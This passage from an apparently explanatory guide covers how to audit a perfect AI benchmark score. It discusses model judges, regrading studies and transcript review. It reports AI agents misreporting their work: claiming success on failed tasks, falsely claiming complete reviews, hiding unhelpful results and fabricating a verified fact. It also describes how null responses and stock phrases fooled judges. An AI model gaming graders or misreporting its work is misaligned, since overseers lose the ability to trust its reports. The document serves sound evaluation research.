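Showing that a benchmark can be exploited does not show how a particular system earned its score. BenchJack studied each benchmark's code only to find ways to score without doing the work, whereas an ordinary agent usually receives only a task and may never look for a flaw. The audit proves that a 1.0 is possible without ability, but it does not show how many published scores were obtained that way.

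The reply is weaker when the problem is a lenient grader. Poor isolation inflates a score only if the agent exploits it, but a missing check can inflate the score of an honest agent that doesn't know the check is missing. A near-miss that passes would therefore be more worrying for the invented example's 200 out of 200 than an exploit that only a determined attacker would find.

The reply is also less convincing when a developer has optimised a system heavily for high scores, since that can reward any route to a pass, including illegitimate ones. IQuest-Coder-V1 shows that agents sometimes take them. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be secure before anyone runs them, because detecting cheating afterwards is unreliable. That is good advice for benchmark makers, but to determine whether an existing score is valid, someone has to examine what the system did.

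## Check a language model used as the grader

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader (a model judge) for work that a program can't easily check, such as an agent's explanation of the shop's policy. The probes for program graders are not enough to test a model judge, because a judge that rejects a null agent's empty answer may still pass a fluent but wrong answer.

### How a model judge works

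The benchmark software sends the judge a prompt with the task, the system's answer and instructions for grading it. The prompt may include a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and a reference answer. The judge replies with a verdict, such as yes or no, or with a rating that the software converts to a number between 0 and 1. If the rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, an answer that meets nine of them scores 0.9. Some judges instead compare two answers, and the system's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

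Evaluators use a language model as the grader mainly because it costs less than human graders and can grade more answers. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, so doctors would have to make tens of thousands of decisions to grade one system by hand.

Language model judges can also be accurate, especially when the prompt includes what a correct answer should contain. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that was given the official answers graded responses to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It passed only 3% of the responses the raters considered wrong. It rejected 15% of those they considered right, for example when a response was correct but not specific enough.

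Replacing a language model grader with code can make the grading less accurate. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on VerifyBench, a collection of answers with known verdicts. OpenAI's o1 graded 95.7% of the answers correctly, while a rule-based program graded 67.0% correctly.

### Why verdicts drift towards the maximum

A vague rubric leaves the judge to set the standard. "Is the answer helpful?" is much easier to satisfy than "Does the answer say that the fare is non-refundable?" In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instructions matter by giving GPT-6 Astra 419 reports that coding agents had written about their work, along with records of the work itself. One prompt simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The other told it to go through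 the claims, check them for four kinds of misstatement and cite the evidence. With the second prompt, the model scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than with the first.

The standard for the top grade may also be too low. If a rating of 1 means "acceptable", a barely adequate answer and a flawless one both receive it. An average of 1.0 then means only that the judge rated every answer acceptable, so a reader should check how the rubric defines its top grade.

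A judge may also give credit for confident prose. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judges on τ²-bench runs in which the agent had either succeeded or failed while claiming success. The best judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The judges also tended to rate agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that failed but claimed success. In a small follow-up test, rewriting the honest admissions in a confident style changed about 20–25% of the verdicts. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

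Finally, a judge may lack the facts it needs. If it receives only the agent's closing message, it can't verify whether the refund exists. But more information doesn't always help. The judges in that study received the whole conversation, including the results of the agent's actions, and adding the full task specification did not improve the best one.

### Preference for its own answers

Judges tend to overrate answers from their own model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They asked each judge whether a program would pass a particular software test, then ran the test to get the true answer. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program that it had written as one that an unrelated model had written. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio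 was 1.8, and a few judges showed no preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias toward a judge's own answers.

On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Hiding which model wrote each answer does not solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when it did not know who had written it.

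Some of this may be ordinary error, because a model's wrong answers tend to be on questions it finds hard, and it will also struggle to grade other models' answers to those questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing a judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on wrong answers from an equally capable model. Pombal and colleagues say that the preference remains after they control for difficulty. For someone checking a 1.0, the cause matters less than the fact that the judge misses more of its own model's mistakes.

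### When an agent grades its own work

The problem is worst when the same model does the work and grades it. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong. A separate judge that misses 30% of errors at random would pass about six of those 20. But if all 20 errors came from the same misreading of the rules, the agent will probably repeat that misreading when it grades itself and pass all 20.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 that an agent called openJiuwen, running the Kimi K3 model, had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy related to a test that its work later failed, but blamed it on something outside its own work. On one task, a different agent program running the same model failed the same two tests, which suggests that the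 blind spot came from the model.

Agents' accounts of their research can be misleading in subtler ways. In an Epoch AI experiment, models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both models implied they had succeeded. Both had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would improve their best result. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention it. Owen and Bye do not consider the write-ups directly untrue, but the write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both. A judge that read only the write-ups could easily have given them high marks.

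Agents also exaggerate how thoroughly they have worked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files that were small enough to read in full. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Across models, that share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

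Smyth and colleagues used a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify the agents' claims. They gave it a list of the files each agent had covered, which a program had worked out from the transcript, so the judge did not have to rely on the agent's account.

The same problem occurs in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In one case, an agent said it had ensured that a database's tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction to create them. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

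Other studies measured how often agents said they had completed a task they had failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots, and *CURA* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also examined AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping.

| Tasks | Agent | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot control, *RUIBench* | Claude Code | 82% |
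| Robot control, *RUIBench* | Codex | 71% |
| Computer use, *CURA* | qwen3.7-plus | 64 of 71 (90%) |
| Computer use, *CURA* | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 118 of 248 (48%) |
| Command-line work, *Finding the Right Fit* | openJiuwen with Kimi K3 | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Agents using four older models | 76% of failures with a stated outcome |

The two computer-use agents show why no standard discount can correct for false claims. The stronger agent, qwen3.7-plus, was right in 81% of its claims of success, compared with 45% for the weaker one, but that was because it failed less often. It never reported a failure, while the weaker agent did so 142 times.

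As with MedAgentBench, a success message from the software does not prove that the task was completed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site and received a forged confirmation. The model declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

### Empty answers that judges accepted

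In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that a model judge could give a high score to a program that ignored every task. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compared a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Their "null model" gave the same response to every instruction. Responses that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the comparisons. But one whose structure confused the judge about which texts it was comparing won 76.8%, and an optimised version won 86.5%. The best verified result from a real model at the time was 57.5%. (All three high figures include the benchmark's adjustment for answer length.)

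That judge is now old, and no ordinary system would produce such a response by accident, so the study is mainly a warning about deliberate manipulation. The self-praising responses, which had nothing to do with the task, failed despite their confident wording, though such wording may still help a plausible answer.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness by accident while training a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward. The model began producing stock opening phrases instead of solutions because the judge accepted them. The researchers then tested judges on five sets of questions, using ten replies that contained only punctuation or an opening phrase. The judges had the correct answers for comparison.

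| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Worst false-pass rate | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% | 0.90 |
| o1 | 6% | 37% | Not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 58% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% | 0.81 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 but still accepted two-thirds of the empty replies, probably because the 500 answers used to measure agreement were ordinary attempts by another model and did not test this weakness. A judge's test results are good evidence only for the kinds of answers included in the test.

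Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was an unreliable remedy. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate to 51% but raised a smaller Qwen model's from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the reply with the correct answer, worked much better for mathematics. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero, but many other questions can't be graded that way. Training new judges on 20,000 examples of empty openings brought their rates close to zero.

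### Leniency on realistic answers

More recently, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) tested a judge on answers with realistic gaps. It had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade constructed answers to 15 science questions, each with a ten-point checklist. The judge was wrong on only 4.7% of the points, and its totals correlated closely with the correct ones (0.92). But it scored answers 0.46 points too high on average. Since it made about 0.47 errors per answer, almost all of them must have been false passes, which can turn a nine out of ten into a perfect score.

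*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, found that 60–65% of the errors made by the best three were false passes, meaning the judge accepted a wrong answer. This share depends partly on how many wrong answers the judges saw, so it is not a false-pass rate. A judge that makes one mistake in a thousand verdicts is excellent, but if that mistake is a false pass, 100% of its errors are false passes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also defines leniency as a share of errors, so readers should check which figure a developer reports.

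Some judges are too strict rather than too lenient. The legal judge described earlier was too strict, and the judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, erred in different directions. Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while another judge did the opposite. Fanar missed about 14 violations for every false alarm with one prompt, but only about five when the prompt included examples. Measuring a judge's leniency therefore requires testing the same model with the same prompt on the same kind of work.

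### How to calibrate a judge

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to provide evidence of a judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, and to design the judge to resist manipulation. Testing usually starts with a set of answers that experts have marked as right or wrong, which the judge grades without seeing the experts' labels.

The judge's rate of agreement with the experts can be badly misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are right and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers but catches none of the 10 mistakes. Its false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers it passes, is 100%.

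Kappa exposes the problem. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

C is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. Here the judge passes everything and the experts pass 90%, so C = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Since P is also 0.9, kappa is zero.

The table compares this judge with two others that also agree with the experts on 90 of the 100 answers.

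| Judge's errors | Agreement | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all 10 wrong answers | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Passes 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones | 90% | 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Rejects 10 right answers | 90% | 0% | 11% | 0.62 |

The third judge would be far more useful for checking a perfect score, because anything it passes is likely to be right. Kappa ranks the three correctly here, but it doesn't show whether a judge's errors are false passes or false fails, so a developer should publish the two rates separately.

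Judges can also appear to agree when nearly all the answers are bad. In *AdversaBench* (2026), which looks for prompts that make models fail, each of three judges rejected about 90% or more of the answers. The judges in two of the pairs agreed 87% of the time, but they would have agreed about as often by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly below zero.

**The sample needs enough wrong answers.** A random sample of a strong system's work contains few mistakes, so it provides very little evidence about false passes. If a judge accepts three of ten wrong answers, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If it accepts 30 of 100, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%. Testers can collect wrong answers from weaker systems, plant faults in correct answers, and add a few empty or irrelevant replies. They should also include real mistakes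 by the system under test. If the judge comes from the same developer as that system, testers should measure its false-pass rate on the system's answers separately, because the rate on other models' answers may be much lower.

To check whether the judge is consistent, the tester runs it several times on the same answers and counts how many verdicts change, then tries small changes to the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 judge designs that differed in model, prompt detail and amount of reasoning. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of 600 items. Consistency does not prove accuracy, since a judge that passes every answer never changes its verdict.

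**Add a judge from another developer.** A second judge can catch errors that the first one misses, but two judges that agree are weaker evidence than they seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. With n judges and a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

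which gives about 3.5 for these ten. If two judges each get 10% of answers wrong, they would both be wrong on 1% of answers if their errors were independent, but on about 2.9% with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

A majority vote doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the majority vote of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers chose that judge after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favour. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. They also found that judges are more prone to self-preference on criteria where they disagree, so a person could check those criteria first.

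## Regrade a sample of the passes

Planted faults and calibration tests show what a grader can miss, but not how much wrong work it accepted from the system behind the score. The most direct way to find out is to have qualified people judge some of the passes again. This is simpler at 1.0 than at other scores. In general, a system's true success rate is

p = sv + (1 − s)w,

where s is the score, v is the share of passes that hold up when people check them, and w is the share of recorded failures that were really correct. With s = 1 there are no failures to review, so the true success rate is simply the share of passes that hold up.

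### How to draw and judge the sample

The tester should draw the passes at random. Picking suspicious ones finds more mistakes, but the share of mistakes among them is a poor estimate of the share among the rest.

Reviewers should be able to do the task themselves. They should judge whether the work achieved the task's purpose, for example whether the customer got the right refund and a correct explanation. If they use the grader's checklist, they will repeat its omissions. They should not know which system did the work or that it passed.

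The tester also mixes in known good work, such as jobs by experienced staff. If the reviewers reject some of it, the tester learns how strict or erratic they are. Mixing in known bad work shows how often they miss a mistake.

In the invented example, reviewers judge 50 of the agent's 200 passes and find that 41 are correct. The agent's estimated true success rate is therefore 82%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 69% to 90%, and about 36 of the 200 passes are probably wrong. That interval applies to similar tasks in general. For the 200 published passes alone, it narrows to about 71% to 89% because the reviewers have already checked a quarter of them. The earlier lower bound of 98.5% no longer applies, since it was valid only if the grader was perfect.

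The right sample size depends on what the tester wants to show.

| Passes regraded | 95% interval if 80% hold up | 95% lower bound if all hold up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 74% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 86% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 94% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 97% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 98.5% |

Regrading 50 passes is enough to overturn a perfect score if the grader is badly wrong, but not enough to confirm the score. If 2% of the passes were false, a sample of 50 would contain none of them 36% of the time.

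A tester can also stratify the sample, which means dividing the passes by task type and drawing some from each group. In the invented example, the correct result in 46 of the 200 tasks is an unchanged database. A proportional sample of 50 would take about 12 passes from those tasks and 38 from the rest, so both kinds would be sure to appear. But 12 passes are too few for a firm conclusion about their group, because even if all 12 held up, the true rate there could be as low as 78%.

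If the tester samples a small group more heavily to learn about it, the overall estimate has to weight each group by its share of the benchmark. For example, if 95% of passes hold up in a group that makes up four-fifths of the benchmark and 50% hold up in the remaining fifth, the correct overall figure is 86%. Equal samples from the two groups, averaged without weighting, would give 72.5%.

### Mistakes and disagreements among reviewers

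Reviewers also reject some good work. If they reject a share r of the known-good work and never accept bad work, the corrected share of passes that hold up is the observed share divided by 1 − r. With r = 5%, the 82% in the invented example becomes 86%. The agent's 1.0 would be correct only if reviewers wrongly rejected 18% of good work.

Reviewers sometimes can't tell whether a passing answer is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A method called PatchDiff generated new inputs and flagged 260 fixes whose behavior differed suspiciously from that of the reference solution. Human reviewers examined 77 of these, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong fixes in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if all the undecided fixes were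 right, to 95%, if they were all wrong.

Requiring reviewers to choose between pass and fail hides this uncertainty. The tester should let them answer "uncertain" and publish two scores, one counting those items as passes and the other counting them as failures. At least two people should judge each item separately, with a third settling disagreements, and the tester should report how often the first two agreed. Frequent disagreement may mean that the task never defined a correct result, in which case more reviewers won't help.

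### Why the standard correction fails at 1.0

Regrading is slow, so evaluators often correct a score using error rates measured on other work. Solving the earlier equation, s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, for the true success rate gives

p = (s − a)/(1 − a − b),

where a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for model judges. It works in the earlier case with s = 0.66, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, where it gives 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, the true rate.

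With s = 1 and b = 0, however, the formula becomes (1 − a)/(1 − a), which is 1 for any a below 1. The corrected score is therefore 1.0 whether the grader accepts 1% of wrong work or 99%. If b is above zero, the formula gives an impossible score, such as 1.17 when a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.

The formula assumes that a false-pass rate measured elsewhere applies to this agent's work, but it may not. Suppose that 36 of the 200 passes in the invented example are wrong. The grader accepted all 36, so its false-pass rate on this agent's mistakes was 100%, even if it rejected 70% of planted faults. Relying on the 70% figure would make the perfect score look like proof that the agent made no mistakes, since the grader should have rejected some of them. Sampling the agent's own passes avoids the assumption because reviewers look at the mistakes the agent actually made.

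A judge's error rates can differ greatly between the systems it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the quality of model judges as J = 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the figures were 0.52 and 0.40.

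The correction also divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the borrowed error rates and the real ones. In the biology test, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that a grader's error rates also hold for kinds of items missing from the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, and corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviews came from people, so the paper calls the transfer of error rates to those pairs "plausible but untested". Reporting a corrected score with that caveat is reasonable when the score is below the maximum.

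### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a regrade of AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for SWE-bench Verified. It hired four maintainers of software in the benchmark, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. According to the published counts, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

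The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, but acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed. They reviewed the patches in waves with at most one patch per task, and were no harsher in later waves.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged (added to their code), and said they would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

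| Comparison of the automated tests with the maintainers | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Merge decisions, unadjusted | 34.9 |
| Merge decisions, adjusted for the human patches | 24.2 |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 |
| Adjusted, pytest only | 43.1 |

The two overall gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of patches on average, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after adjustment, though these averages suggest a slightly smaller share, about 42%.

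The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The main finding is sound, since a gap remains even at the low end of that range, but 24.2 points is much too precise an estimate of its size.

Only one reviewer graded the pytest patches, so the large gap there may be due to the reviewer or to the patches. METR had two maintainers review scikit-learn patches, but it gave them different patches and reports no agreement rate, so its results don't show whether the reviewers were strict or the patches were bad.

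The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch that had passed the tests:

- It did not fix the reported problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not solve the task. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models.

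A patch that fixes the bug but has poor code quality has still done the task, so it is not a false pass in the sense used here. Only the first two reasons count against the grader, so the 24.2 points probably overstate its errors. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The result was similar, so small complaints about style do not explain the whole gap.

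METR lists several other caveats:

- The agents had one attempt and could not revise their work after a review, as human programmers usually can.
- The models are old by now, and newer ones might do better.
- The maintainers worked without the automated checks that they normally have.
- METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient.
- They ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

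METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. In its small check of failing patches, it found a valid one for only one of 27 tasks, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that valid patches fail more often than that. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged". METR claims only that maintainers would not merge these patches as submitted, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

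### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, audited SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations on each three times, for 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The audit found 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails.

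VentureBeat describes these figures as how often the tests accepted wrong work and rejected correct work, which would make them the rates a and b. But it also reports that about 32% of all the verdicts were wrong. If a were 8.5% and b were 24%, the overall error rate would lie between them. The two figures add up to about 32%, so they must both be shares of all the attempts.

This matters to anyone who wants to use the figures. The table converts them for three possible pass rates.

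| Attempts that passed the tests | Share of passes that were wrong | False-pass rate, a | False-fail rate, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 19% | 43% |
| 50% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 60% | 14% | 35% | 32% |

The share of passes that fail a regrade is therefore probably about twice the 8.5% in the headlines, and the share of wrong work that the tests accept is even higher.

For flaws in the tasks, the audit is also closer to a sample of 30 tasks than of 900 attempts. A single unfair task could make all 30 attempts at it fail wrongly, which would add 3.3 percentage points to the false-fail rate.

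A model did the judging, so some of its "wrong" verdicts may be mistakes. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, mentions a team review that used both human experts and a model judge. According to the talk's web page, the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is not the same as a measured error rate.

Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the audit while launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the same method found only 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails. But it published the tasks and the agents' transcripts, so others can check its work. The finding that SWE-bench Pro has serious problems is credible, since OpenAI later reached the same conclusion, but the near-perfect result for DeepSWE has held up less well.

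### Regrading with generated tests

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) regraded passes with software tests instead of opinions. For each pass, a GPT-5.5 agent compares the patch with the task description and writes new tests for requirements that the patch may violate. The method keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. Another agent then checks whether the task description asks for the tested behaviour. If it does, the pass counts as refuted, and anyone can rerun the test to see the failure.

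| Benchmark | Passes audited | Passes refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

On DeepSWE, the refuted passes are about 20% of all attempts, compared with the 0.3% that Datacurve found. Zhang and colleagues got incomplete solutions past DeepSWE's tests, which also suggests that 0.3% is too low. Datacurve's judge assessed each patch once, while the *TestJack* agent searched for a case where it would fail, and an auditor who searches harder will usually find more mistakes.

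But 43.5% may be too high, because it also depends on what counts as a requirement. Task descriptions often leave requirements unstated, and Yao and colleagues treat these as binding unless more than half of the models with passing patches mostly ignored them. They also tried a version that audits only a few passes per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks it refuted 1,863 passes, but the full version had refuted only 49% of those. Yao and colleagues blame most of the disagreement on vague task descriptions. Someone who understands the task would still have to decide which failures matter.

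On SWE-bench Verified, *TestJack* refuted under 8% of the passes, while METR's figures imply that maintainers would reject about 42% even after adjustment. Newer models explain some of the difference, since *TestJack* used GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark. Much of the rest is probably working code that maintainers don't want to keep.

### Combining human and model verdicts

A tester can also use people to correct a model judge. The judge grades a large number of passes, people regrade a small random sample of them, and the difference on that sample shows how generous the judge is. The estimate is

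judge's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on the shared sample).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of 950 passes. On 50 others, people accept 82% and the judge accepts 88%. The judge's rate is six points too high on those 50, so subtracting six points from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 84%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It uses the judge's errors on the system's own work, unlike the formula that fails at 1.0.

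The benchmark's original grader can't serve as the judge when the score is 1.0. In the invented example it passed all 200 tasks, so the method gives 1 + (0.82 − 1) = 0.82, the same as the estimate from the human grades alone. The tester needs a different judge that rejects some of the passes.

Even a good judge saves less work than one might expect. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that n human verdicts combined with any number of model verdicts are worth at most

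n/(1 − ρ²)

human verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also proved that if the judge is right no more often than the system it grades, and at least half the time, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. In that case, 50 human verdicts are worth at most 100, however many passes the judge grades.

This is a particular problem when scores are close to 1.0, because few judges are right more often than an almost perfect system. The next table applies the formula to a judge that accepts 30% of wrong work and rejects 5% of correct work.

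| System's true success rate | How often the judge is right | Most that 50 human verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 90.5% | 91 |
| 90% | 92.5% | 80 |
| 98% | 94.5% | 58 |

The judge becomes less useful as the system improves, even though it is right more often. At a true success rate of 98%, it catches real mistakes in 1.4% of tasks and wrongly rejects good work in 4.9%, so most of its rejections are false alarms. Dorner and colleagues make the more general point that a judge can agree with the truth almost all the time and still save no human work.

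In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the saving stayed below a factor of two, and was often much smaller, unless a strong model judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the limit is mathematical and applies to new ones too. It also applies to poorly instructed human raters, so hiring cheap reviewers instead of experts doesn't avoid it.

The factor of two does not apply if checking the work is much easier than doing it, which may be the case in customer service. An agent has to question the customer, find the order and interpret the policy, but a judge that has the correct refund amount only needs to compare it with the records. Such a judge could be right more often than the agent, which would reduce the number of human verdicts needed.

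## Read how the tasks were passed

A regrade shows whether the work was correct, but not how the agent produced it. An agent that copied a correct fix from the internet will pass every regrade. To find out how the agent passed, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of what it wrote and did during the task.

### What a transcript adds

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much a model judge misses when it is given only the final answer. The study used 400 transcripts from a simulated support desk, some with planted faults. Four types of fault left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. It flagged the fault-free versions of those runs just as often, because its input was the same, so its flags did not distinguish the two. When the same model checked each step, it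 caught every fault of the four types and wrongly flagged none of 100 fault-free runs. Real transcripts are longer and messier, and reviewers do much worse on them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent can pass a coding task by understanding the bug or by taking the fix from the project's history. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass unearned if the agent got full credit without showing the ability that the task tests. Their stricter category, the violation, requires evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the task and that this affected the grade or could have done so by design.

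In one unearned pass, an agent fetched a web article that listed works of art but got only its opening words. The agent still said that the article ranked a particular work at number 17 and that it had verified everything. It had probably made this up, but Luo and colleagues did not call the pass a violation because nothing showed that the agent was exploiting a known weakness in the grader.

Both kinds of unearned pass matter when checking a perfect score. CAISI's *Background* explains that a solution undermines a measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. The model's intent matters more when deciding whether to trust it with real work.

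An agent can pass a task through a poor process without the pass being false. *AgentLens* (2026) examined "lucky passes", correct results from a poor process, and found that they made up 0.5% to 23.2% of successes, depending on the model. In some, the agent repeated similar attempts until one worked, which is inefficient but valid. In others, it wrote an incomplete fix that the tests failed to catch, which is a false pass.

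### Signs of an unearned pass

Reviewers can't closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they look for signs that a pass deserves attention. Each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it matters | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No step in the transcript could have produced the answer | The answer came from memory, a guess or something the agent found | The transcript leaves out some of the agent's reasoning |
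| The run is much shorter than the task should need | The agent may have found a shortcut | The task is easier than it looks |
| The agent gives identical outputs for different tasks | The grader may accept an answer that ignores the task | The tasks really do have the same answer |
| The agent passes hard tasks but fails easy ones | Ability should produce the opposite pattern, so the hard answers may have been available | The easy tasks are broken |
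| The agent pays attention to the scoring instead of the task | It may be fitting its work to the grader | It is checking the required format |

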